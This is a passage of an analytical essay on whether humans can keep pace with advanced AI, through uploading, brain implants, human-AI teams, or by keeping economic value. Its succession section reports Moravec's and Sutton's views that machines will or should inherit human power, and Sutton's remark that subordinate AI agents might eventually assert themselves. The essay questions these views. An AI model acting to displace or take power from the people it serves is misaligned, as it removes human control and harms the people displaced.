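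Even a conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned. Suppose engineers scan Dave's brain without harming it and run a conscious copy on a computer. There are now two conscious beings, and it is natural to say that the biological one is Dave and should keep his possessions and friends. If the copy isn't Dave while the original lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make the copy Dave. By this reasoning, a scan that destroys the brain kills the person.

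But suppose doctors instead replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain every month. Losing 1 per cent doesn't seem to turn him into someone else, so he is still Dave after the first month and, by repeating the step, after the hundredth. The speed shouldn't matter, whether the doctors take years, hours or seconds. At the extreme they replace the whole brain at once, and by this reasoning Dave survives that too.

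The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument has a false premise. The second argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing all the grains does. Perhaps Dave survives a little less with each replacement. Chalmers answers that the ordinary renewal of matter in our brains might then be killing us too. But a living brain renews itself, and anyone who believes that a person is a living organism can treat this renewal differently from an operation that installs silicon.

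In another puzzle, a ship's owners replace every plank over the years. Most people would call it the same ship. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes imagined somebody saving the old planks and building a second ship from them. If doctors kept Dave's neurons and put them back together, there would again be two candidates for Dave, and gradual uploading would look much more like copying.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, and he would happily do it himself if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological body. He would hesitate to undergo a scan that destroyed his brain. Philosophers disagree with each other about a similar case. In a 2009 survey, 931 philosophers answered a question about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds an exact copy from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller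 survives, and 31 per cent towards the view that the traveller dies.

Uploaded people would presumably want to improve themselves. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign if it happened gradually and each stage were psychologically continuous with the last. Vinge was more uneasy. He thought a mind that never grew would seem like a repeating tape after a few thousand years, but he wondered how much fellow-feeling a mind that did grow could have for its original self. If the later mind no longer shared the original's memories or concerns, augmenting a person would be little different from leaving a successor.

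### The case for machine successors

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was happy for robots to succeed humans. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted that robots would reach general human competence between 2030 and 2040 and would eventually run all the essential industries. Voters would tax the robot companies and lower the retirement age "towards birth", giving humanity a long, comfortable retirement. The robots would have no vote, and their makers would design them to enjoy serving people.

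In this scenario, machines take over people's livelihoods but leave them in charge of collective decisions. This arrangement looks fragile because people would have an income only as long as they kept political control, and companies run by superhuman minds would have an obvious interest in how people voted. Moravec relied on laws built into the companies' software to keep the companies honest.

In a 1995 interview excerpted by Elon University, Moravec predicted that machine intelligence would gently eliminate humans and remember them kindly. He could accept this partly because evolution fitted our brains for Stone Age villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, and he blamed the mismatch with modern life for many of the world's troubles. He also saw intelligent machines as our kin. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) calls them "children of our minds" and says they will learn our skills and share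 our values, so we will want them to outdo us.

But parents who want their children to outdo them don't usually want to be eliminated, and they have good reason to believe that their children have feelings. Nobody has shown that machines will share our values, and if they don't, they will be our heirs only in the sense of coming after us.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, thinks that succession is inevitable. He gave Patel an argument in four steps:

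1. Humanity has no single authority and no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The conclusion covers augmented humans as well as AI, so we can't infer from it whether machines will replace people. The last step is also open to doubt. The cleverest people don't generally run countries, although the much larger gap in intelligence between humans and other apes did bring us power. Countries can also restrict one technology without agreeing on how to run the world, as they did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

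Something inevitable can still be bad, so Sutton argues separately that people should welcome succession. He says understanding intelligence would fulfil an ambition people have had for thousands of years. He also asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe. Dust became stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds would understand intelligence and could improve it deliberately. He adds that humanity's record is poor and that we shouldn't feel entitled to a future arranged for us just because we were here first.

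NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good". He was more careful with Patel and acknowledged that some forms of succession would be bad. His contrast between copying and design doesn't fit current AI very well, because engineers train these systems on data and only partly understand the result.

Patel accepted all four steps but denied that kinship should reassure anyone. The Nazis were human too, he argued, and that is no reason to hand them the future. He also thought that disliking the present isn't enough reason to welcome change. A Russian who wanted change in the 1900s would have been wise to ask what kind before supporting a revolution. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls governments or atom bombs. That is true, but it doesn't mean they should accept losing the influence they have.

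People now alive have the most to lose. They have plans and children, and most have never agreed to make way for anything. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which he called a very important point. By that standard, machines could take humanity's place only with the agreement of the people they displaced. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession will happen whatever anyone decides. Appealing to the universe's point of view doesn't help, because as far as anybody knows the universe has no preferences. If succession is good, it has to be good for either people or their successors.

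Replacing people could be good for the successors only if they were conscious. Chalmers's argument gives some support to the idea that an exact working copy of a brain would be conscious, but Sutton's successors would be new designs, perhaps organised quite differently from any brain. No instrument can detect consciousness, so people might hand over the world to machines that feel nothing, and nobody who cared about the mistake could ever discover it.

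Doubts about machine consciousness also make Moravec's retirement plan harder to judge. If the robots feel nothing, keeping them as servants harms nobody, but leaving them the world would be a terrible waste. If they have feelings, leaving them the world might be worth something, but designing them to enjoy servitude would need a much better justification than their owners' convenience. Unlike Moravec, Sutton warned against keeping AI agents in an inferior position, partly because they might eventually assert themselves anyway, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*.

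### Ito's extended intelligence

In *Resisting Reduction*, Joi Ito (2017), then director of the MIT Media Lab, proposed ecosystems as a better model for AI than a single quantity of intelligence that grows until its owner ends up with everything, an idea he rejected. In an ecosystem, many "currencies" interact and keep one another in check. Boing Boing's *Resisting Reduction Manifesto* (2017) quotes his view that we should judge systems by "vigor and health rather than scale or power".

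Ito called his alternative "extended intelligence". *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) quotes him recommending that we think about the whole system that people and machines form together instead of setting one against the other. In the same article, Ito describes the singularity as a religion created mostly by people who have had great success with computers. That success may explain why some of them believe in it, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

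Ito's proposal works better as advice about what to aim for. He asks whether the arrangement is good to live in, rather than whether people or machines end up with more power. But a system can do well as a whole without having a good place for every part. The company whose manager approves everything unread might be thriving. Sutton also prefers decentralised cooperation to a common purpose, as Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports, but he still expects the most intelligent agents to end up with the power. An ecosystem can stay healthy long after one of its species has died out, so anyone who wants people to remain has to make that a separate aim.

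## Whether people could keep pace by joining with machines

Chalmers hoped that people would become superintelligent themselves, and some of the people building AI hope so too. They want people to join with machines early enough to keep up with them. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. Engineers will learn to connect people's brains to computers, or to copy brains into computers.
2. Whoever comes out of this will still be the person who went in.
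3. That person will be able to improve as fast as AI does on its own.

Whether a person would survive gradual uploading is a puzzle about personal identity. Even if they would, uploading would let people keep pace with machines only if it arrived in time and made them fast enough.

### What Kurzweil, Musk and Altman expect

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps his earlier dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He expects nanobots, robots on the scale of molecules, to enter the brain through its capillaries in the 2030s. They would link the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of our abstract thinking, to online computers. This would expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045, and people would not have to compete with the machines because the machines would be part of them.

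Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted that nanobots would scan the brain from inside during the 2020s, and nothing close to that exists yet. The neuroscientist David Linden thought the brain has too little free space for nanobots to move around. He also said that Kurzweil confused biological data, which may grow exponentially, with biological insight, which grows much more slowly.

Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, for a similar reason. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), quotes him as saying that the company's long-term purpose is to let us "be symbiotic with AI", because communicating with our fingers is too slow. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 he promised that the output of Neuralink's first product would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a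 few years".

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, that people had already begun to merge with machines through their phones. He thought the merger might continue through electrodes in the brain, or just through close friendships with chatbots. He said a merger was probably the best case, because two species that want the same thing tend to come into conflict. A friendship with a chatbot might reduce that conflict, but it wouldn't make anyone think faster.

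### How brain implants work

Neurons signal with electrical pulses called spikes, each lasting about a thousandth of a second. An electrode in the brain picks up spikes from the few cells nearest it. The implant's user tries to make certain movements while software learns which patterns of spikes accompany each one. The software can then turn new spikes into cursor movements, letters or words. To send information the other way, a device passes a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants have restored hearing for decades by stimulating the auditory nerve this way. But the current spreads, so it usually sets off many cells at once, including some the engineers did not want to reach.

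Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That month it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell the device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that this permission is not approval of the implant.

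The participants have serious paralysis, and for them the results are impressive. Some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). El Español reports 75 words a minute for a prototype that decodes attempted speech, but no regulator or scientific journal has confirmed that figure. BrainGate, an academic project, tested a typing implant in two people. The faster typed 22 words a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

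Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking the right target out of about 1,000 once a second is roughly 10 bits per second. The best participant in a 2017 Stanford trial reached 3.7, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*. In 2024 Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, reached 9.51 with only 15 per cent of his electrodes active, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* The company's record in October 2026 was 11.32, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026).

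The newest record is only 19 per cent above what Arbaugh achieved with about 150 working electrodes. In 2024, Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the existing record by orders of magnitude in the coming years.

Neuralink says 11.32 bits a second is better than most able-bodied people can do, and puts the average for mouse users at 8 to 10. But mouse users in *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) averaged about 5 to 6 on different tasks, so results from different tests are hard to compare. Brainfingers, a headband that requires no surgery, reached less than half a bit a second.

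Neuralink planned high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery for 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk*. Musk also promised an implant with three times the capability and a device, Blindsight, that would give blind people some vision, LatestLY's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Reaches 21 Global Trial Participants* reports. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised about $250 million in January 2026. It hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, without implants in brain tissue. It describes itself as a research laboratory with a long-term mission, and its stated aim is closer to merging people with AI than anything Neuralink has tested on patients.

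### Ten bits a second

Musk's argument assumes that a fast mind is waiting for slow fingers. Zheng and Meister argue that the mind is about as slow as the fingers. An expert typist writes 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which makes 10 bits a second. By the same count, the implants have not yet caught up with ordinary speech or fast typing:

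| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink finger typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Neuralink speech prototype | 75 | 6.3 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

Tasks that don't depend on quick muscles give similar results. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and a champion needed around 5.5 seconds to take one in, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards took in about 18 bits a second. Zheng and Meister also collected some higher estimates, with 30 to 50 for recognising objects and 39 for speech in one study of 17 languages, so 10 is only a rough figure. But the difference between 10 and 50 is tiny compared with the roughly 1.6 billion bits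 a second that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate he could reach by telephone. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" can get around this limit. People seem to pursue only one train of thought at a time, and nobody knows why.

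One objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times that including the unconscious signals for standing and walking would make the figure vastly higher (Zimmer, 2024). Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, estimates part of this in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He calculates that describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions and updated ten times a second, takes about 465 bits a second. However, Sauerbrei accepts the low estimate for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter here because a faster sense of balance wouldn't help someone keep up with an AI researcher.

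Angle also points out that an implant may need to record far more data than it sends. A speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a number plate, even though the plate has only a few characters. He argues that experience is richer than decisions, since nobody who can see would swap their eyesight for a spoken description. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't show that a healthy person would think faster with one.

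A more serious objection is that everyone in these studies was using their body. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts that a faster stream of plans or meanings might exist inside the brain, where tests of behaviour would miss it, but still expects the gains from better implants to shrink. A device may detect a word that is only one of several the person might say, or one they have decided to keep private. The person still has to choose what to say, which takes time however many electrodes there are.

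The speed of the hardware can therefore be misleading. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits a second for its implant. The company got that figure by playing tones to sheep and decoding them from the animals' brain activity, so it measures how much information the device can carry and doesn't show that a person could compose messages 20 times as fast as a typist.

Learning may be even harder to speed up. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who memorised at a champion's pace, day and night for 100 years, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. A computer can copy that much in seconds. Jiang doubts that an implant could install a physical skill such as playing the piano, because the skill depends on the player's hands, muscles and hearing as well as the brain. An implant might be able to add purely factual knowledge, but nobody has shown how.

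A command of a few bits could still start hours of programming. Neuralink is testing a feature that lets a user think "Hey Neuralink" and hand a task to Grok, an AI system from another of Musk's companies. But people without implants can already start such work by speaking, and Grok would do all the programming.

### Copying the brain

Whole-brain emulation would get rid of slow neurons. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into recording the brain's activity, mapping its structure and modelling it on a computer.

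The only known way to map every connection in a brain destroys it. Naam describes a machine that Kenneth Hayworth built at Harvard. Hayworth fills the tissue with hardening plastic and cuts it into slices 30 nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each slice in pixels 5 nanometres wide. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Simulating the brain also requires equations for how each cell responds to the signals it receives.

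In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. The researchers had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of the neurons in that sample while the mouse was alive. The sample is roughly 1/500 of a mouse's brain, and a human brain is more than 2,000 times as large as a mouse's.

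A wiring map leaves out much of what makes a brain work. It doesn't directly show how strong each connection is, how it changes with learning, or how chemicals such as serotonin alter whole circuits. Naam notes that the simulations of his day also lacked receptors for drugs to act on, glial cells (which support neurons and may take part in thinking) and electric fields, through which neurons can influence each other without a connection. He believes uploading is possible, and that some of these details may not matter. But he expects early uploads to have faults, perhaps including mental illness, and would rather let somebody else go first.

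The evidence from small animals is mixed. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, but 40 years later no simulation reproduces everything the worm does. Philip Shiu, a co-author of the brain emulation report, and other researchers built a simple model from the fly map that correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and start the fly feeding. Wiring alone can therefore explain some behaviour, but people would want an upload to reproduce more than their reflexes.

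Mapping a human brain is also far too expensive to be practical today. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that a complete map of one mouse brain would cost billions of dollars, mostly for correcting the mapping software's mistakes. The fly map took about 33 person-years of such corrections. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take 20 million person-years. The images of the mouse sample fill 1,600 terabytes, so images of a whole human brain would fill about 1.9 billion terabytes. At $15 a terabyte, the disks alone would cost nearly $30 billion. Better software and compression should bring these figures down a great deal.

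Computing power may be less of an obstacle than scanning the brain. Kurzweil estimated in his 2005 book that running an upload could take as many as 10¹⁹ calculations a second, about the capacity of 10,000 H100 chips. He expected the technology for uploading by 2040, and in his newer book he predicts that nanobots will copy the contents of living brains in the early 2040s. Naam also thought computers would be fast enough by about 2035 to 2040. He differed from Kurzweil mainly on scanning, and saw no sign that anyone could map a living brain's connections from outside within a century.

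### Genes and drugs

Biological enhancement is slower still. If parents chose an embryo for its genes in 2027, the child would be unlikely to begin a research career before 2050. The gain would also be small, since Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the embryo with the best genetic score would average only about 2.5 IQ points more than its siblings. Drugs act within hours, but in pooled trials modafinil and methylphenidate helped healthy adults only slightly. More powerful methods may be developed, but any change to embryos would still take a childhood to have its effect.

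### When one half stays slow

Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and a machine can take over nine hours of that work. The person still spends one hour on judgement, which no implant shortens, even though the machine could have done that part just as well.

| Speed of the machine compared with a person | Person and machine together | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.9 hours | 1 hour |
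| 100 times | 1.09 hours | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 1.01 hours | 36 seconds |

At first, including the person roughly doubles the time the work takes. Later, the person accounts for nearly all of that time, so further improvements to the machine barely speed up the pair. When AI research runs into the same kind of bottleneck, engineers can try to automate the slow part, but here the slow part is the person the technology was supposed to help.

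A faster connection would save only the time the person spends reading and typing. If that is five minutes of the hour, even a perfect implant would leave 55 minutes of thinking. The pair could keep up if the person did less. For the pair to finish within twice the time the machine needs alone, the person could spend at most six minutes on the job if the machine is 100 times as fast, and 36 seconds if it is 1,000 times as fast. With only 36 seconds, the person is close to the manager who approves every recommendation without reading it.

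Kurzweil says that the machine part would do more and more of the thinking and would still be us. But if intelligence grew a millionfold while the biological brain stayed the same, the brain would contribute about a millionth of the total. Such a being might keep pace, but it would be almost entirely a machine, so, as with an uploaded mind, it would be an open question whether it was still the same person.

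An emulation doesn't have this problem, because it could run as fast as its hardware allowed. Based on Kurzweil's figure, running one 1,000 times faster than a brain would take about ten million H100s, if the work could be divided among that many chips. But speed is only part of improvement. Engineers can rebuild an ordinary AI however they like and throw away the versions that fail. An emulated person would want to remain recognisably themselves after every change, and nobody could ethically discard the failures. Because of these limits, an emulated person would probably improve more slowly than an ordinary AI, even with equal hardware.

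### AI first, augmentation second

Supporters of merging can reply that AI will speed up neuroscience, and it has already begun to. Software does most of the tracing in brain maps, and the fly map would have taken far longer without it. Neuralink trained an AI model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity. Chip.pl reports that some users now need about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day, and that in one experiment a decoder still worked about 20 months after calibration. An AI far better than any neuroscientist might solve problems that look hopeless now, including how to scan a living brain.

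Trials on patients would still take time, because even a superintelligence could not observe ten years of an implant's side effects in a month.

More importantly, this reply changes the order of events. If people need a superhuman neuroscientist to make them superhuman, the AI has to exist before they can join with it. They would then be catching up rather than keeping pace, and would meanwhile rely on the AI to help them and perhaps to wait for them. Musk and Altman wanted a merger partly as protection against being left behind or coming into conflict with AI, but it can't protect anyone during the years before it is ready.

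The order could be different if AI progressed slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI around 2050 if it comes this century, which would leave more than 20 years for scanning and implants to improve. Governments could also try to delay AGI. The extra time would mainly help emulation, which has the most left to do, because an implant would still leave people thinking at their current speed.

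## Whether people still add anything when the machine is better

People who can't keep pace with a machine might still improve its work by noticing what it misses. Many people hope that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. Chess players have tested this since the 1990s.

### Chess teams of people and computers

Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess" in 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. Each player used a chess program to examine possible moves but made the final decision. The program was supposed to handle calculation while the player handled strategy. "Freestyle" tournaments were later open to people, programs and any combination of the two. Players call the mixed teams "centaurs".

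Early chess results favoured teams of people and computers. In 2005 a team called ZackS, with no titled players, finished ahead of three grandmasters who also had computer help, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*. A 16-processor version of Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of its day, played the same event without human help and failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*.

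But teams of humans and computers, known as centaurs, never had an overwhelming advantage over computers playing alone. In 2006 the chess program Rybka, playing unassisted, came third, one place behind a team of Rybka and its programmer, Vasik Rajlich (standings in Nickel, *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in the opening stage, then sixth in a final that Rajlich and his wife won. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a later study, used a stronger program to check the moves that centaurs and computers made between 2005 and 2008. Centaurs had 85 of the 100 highest rates of choosing the stronger program's preferred move, but computers made slightly smaller errors on average.

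By 2014 the centaurs' lead was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reported on a tournament after 18 of its 29 rounds. In 96 games against programs playing alone, centaurs had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13. If the 37 decisive games had been coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about one time in ten, so luck could explain the lead. The people on these teams managed the clock, compared several programs, and chose between moves that the programs rated equally. They also made operating mistakes and used time that a program alone would have spent calculating.

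In a similar chess tournament in 2017, a program finished first and the best centaur (a human paired with a program) finished third. In 2024 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that programs had for years been too strong for such pairing to make sense. According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner's main job had been to decide which program to trust when they disagreed, and a program now makes that choice too.

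In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program, but they have found it harder and harder to add anything to the programs' play. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87 per cent of the games in one world championship final ended in draws. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, describes winning a later championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. A few years earlier, he could still find strong moves that programs missed. Since programs began to use neural networks, strong tournaments have regularly ended without a single win.

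These draws show that people have little room to help, but not that they do harm, since even a better program can't win if both sides play almost perfectly.

avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, quotes Gwern's prediction that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years before the human becomes a liability. Chess fits this roughly. One reader objected that chess has fixed rules and hides nothing from the players, unlike most human work. Gwern answered that Cowen and Kasparov had been the first to generalise from chess. That is a fair reply to them, but it doesn't show that other work will go the same way.

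### Good moves that nobody can pick out

A weaker chess player can still find the better move in some positions. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) tested whether a team can take advantage of this. Their simulated "human" was Maia, a program that imitates strong amateur players. Its partner was Leela, which learned chess entirely by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a "manager" chose between them. The table shows the average score per game against a third program when Maia and Leela were about equally strong. A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

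| Player or manager | Average score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team managed by a strong chess program | up to 0.50 |
| Team managed by a network trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Team managed by an "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The strong chess program would have scored 0.94 if it had played the games itself, but it was a mediocre manager, probably because it chose moves that it could have followed up well but Maia and Leela could not.

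The researchers then paired Maia with increasingly strong versions of Leela. At first the team still did slightly better than Leela alone, but as the gap widened, the advantage disappeared with both realistic managers. The oracle still found moves by the weaker partner, Maia, that were worth playing. No real team could identify those moves the same way, because the oracle relied on knowing exactly how the opponent would reply.

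Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, argue that once a machine is far better at a decision, a person has many more chances to worsen its choice than to improve it. They expect people to remain useful in higher-level work such as setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions. Cowen's example suggests that people may not remain useful in choosing tools. Setting objectives is different, because a chess program does not determine whether winning at chess is worth anyone's time.

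People can also learn from a machine and then decide without it. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which four elite grandmasters studied ideas extracted from the chess program AlphaZero and then solved positions better than before. This training directly augmented the grandmasters' own skill, although they are still far weaker than the program.

### Experiments outside chess

Researchers who study mixed teams compare them with two different baselines. A team shows augmentation if it does better than the person alone. It shows synergy only if it also does better than the machine alone. If P is performance, H the human and A the AI, the gain from synergy is:

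P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two partners working alone. If the better partner's results follow a bell curve, an average team would rank at about the 41st percentile of those results.

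The result depended strongly on which partner was better. The team beat both partners by 0.46 on average when the person was better, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One of the studies shows how this can happen. It used the same design for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
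|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If the person's mistakes on the hotel reviews were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them would have been right about 88 per cent of the time. A person who was good at judging which of them to believe could therefore have made the team much more accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine. The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems the researchers examined.

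Teams also lost performance when they chose between fixed options, but seemed to gain when they created something, such as a text or an image. The average gain on creative tasks was 0.19, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Few of the experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job, which might have worked better than having both attempt the whole job.

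Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, the same three researchers published an update on generative AI, the kind behind chatbots (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). It drew 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53, but still fell short of the better partner, by 0.35, so better AI had not produced synergy.

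The second figure is less reliable than the first because only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis excludes work that has not been through peer review, which takes time, so it probably offers little evidence about the models of late 2026. It does offer some support for dividing the work, since teams whose members handled different parts of a task came closer to synergy or exceeded it more often. But the researchers warn that something else about those experiments might explain the difference.

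If this pattern holds, once AI overtakes people at a task, giving a person the final say will probably make the result worse. An employer might still want a person in that role for legal or ethical reasons, or because nobody trusts the AI's aims. But showing that a person and an AI do better work together requires comparing them with the AI alone, which most experiments don't do.

### Worse at everything and still useful

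Researchers use chess and laboratory tasks to study who should make a given decision, while economists ask whether it is worth giving a person some of the work when the machine has other things to do. Someone who is worse than the machine at every task can still have a comparative advantage in one, meaning that they give up less other work by doing it than the machine would.

Suppose a company needs 20 reports an hour and wants as many designs as possible in the time left over. One AI system can produce 20 designs or 40 reports an hour, while a person can produce one design or ten reports.

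| Arrangement | Reports | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 20 | 10 |
| AI, plus a person making designs | 20 | 11 |
| AI, plus a person writing reports | 20 | 15 |

The AI could make half a design in the time it takes to write a report, while the person could make only a tenth of a design in the time they take to write one. If the person spends an hour writing ten reports, the AI saves a quarter of an hour and can make five more designs, whereas the person could have made only one in that hour.

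Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the same idea by comparing people to ants. Even if an AI were as far above people as people are above ants, it might gain by trading with people, because its time would always have other uses.

The example assumes that the person's reports are as good as the machine's and that nobody has to check them. If the AI needed more than fifteen minutes to explain the job and correct the mistakes, it would finish sooner by writing the reports itself. The person would then be a net hindrance, like the chess player who mainly spoils good moves.

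It also assumes the company can't get a second AI. Suppose it can rent one for $2 an hour. Ten reports take a quarter of an hour of machine time, so the machine can do an hour of the person's work for 50 cents. The company might keep paying more for a while out of habit or because switching takes effort, but a competitor that switched could undercut it. A minimum wage above 50 cents wouldn't protect the job, because it would give the company a stronger reason to use the machine.

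Comparative advantage guarantees that a person is worth hiring at some wage, provided that dealing with them costs little enough, but that wage may be too low to live on. It depends on how scarce machine time is. If demand from other companies raised the AI's rental price to $200 an hour, the same hour of human work could earn up to $50.

### Restrepo's economy after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what this would mean for a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. The amount of each kind of work that gets done is:

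X = L + Q/α

L is the work that people do, Q is the compute used for the same kind of work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. For the reports, α is 15 minutes of machine time per hour of human work.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, which growth doesn't need. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work entirely to people because the compute is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports his suggestion that the economy could keep growing without machines ever taking over a large part of what people do now.

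Keeping a job would not mean keeping a share of the growth. In the long run, according to Restrepo, wages approach the value of the compute that it would take to replace the worker, and labour's share of national income approaches zero. The two results are easy to confuse. Suppose it would take one unit of compute to replace all human work, and that output is proportional to total compute plus that one unit:

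| Units of compute | Total output | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1% |
| 999 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Workers' total pay is the same in every row, but their share shrinks because all the growth goes to whoever owns the compute. A person who owned some of it could become very rich, while someone who earned only wages would see no further rise in income.

Wages don't necessarily fall when AI becomes more efficient, either. If better software halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much and be worth twice as much, so wages would stay the same. A worker's wage falls if the compute needed to do their job drops faster than the compute needed for other jobs, as has already happened in the 50-cent example.

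Restrepo's model depends on the assumption that compute can do everything. In their *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian call the model parsimonious and its predictions striking. The model leaves out, for instance, the land and energy that both people and data centres need. If demand from data centres raised the prices of land and energy, a constant wage could buy less of them.

### Work that people want a person to do

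The largest exception would be work whose value depends on a person doing it. In chess, a program on a phone can beat the world champion, yet people still follow championships between human players, and tournaments ban the programs. Many people might also want a human priest, a human nurse at a deathbed, or to hear a friend play in a band. No amount of compute would replace these workers, so the price of compute would not limit their wages.

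If people always spent a tenth of their income on such work, labour's share of income would never fall below a tenth, contrary to Restrepo's result that it goes to zero. If incomes rose a hundredfold, spending on this work would too, and so would the workers' pay if their number stayed the same.

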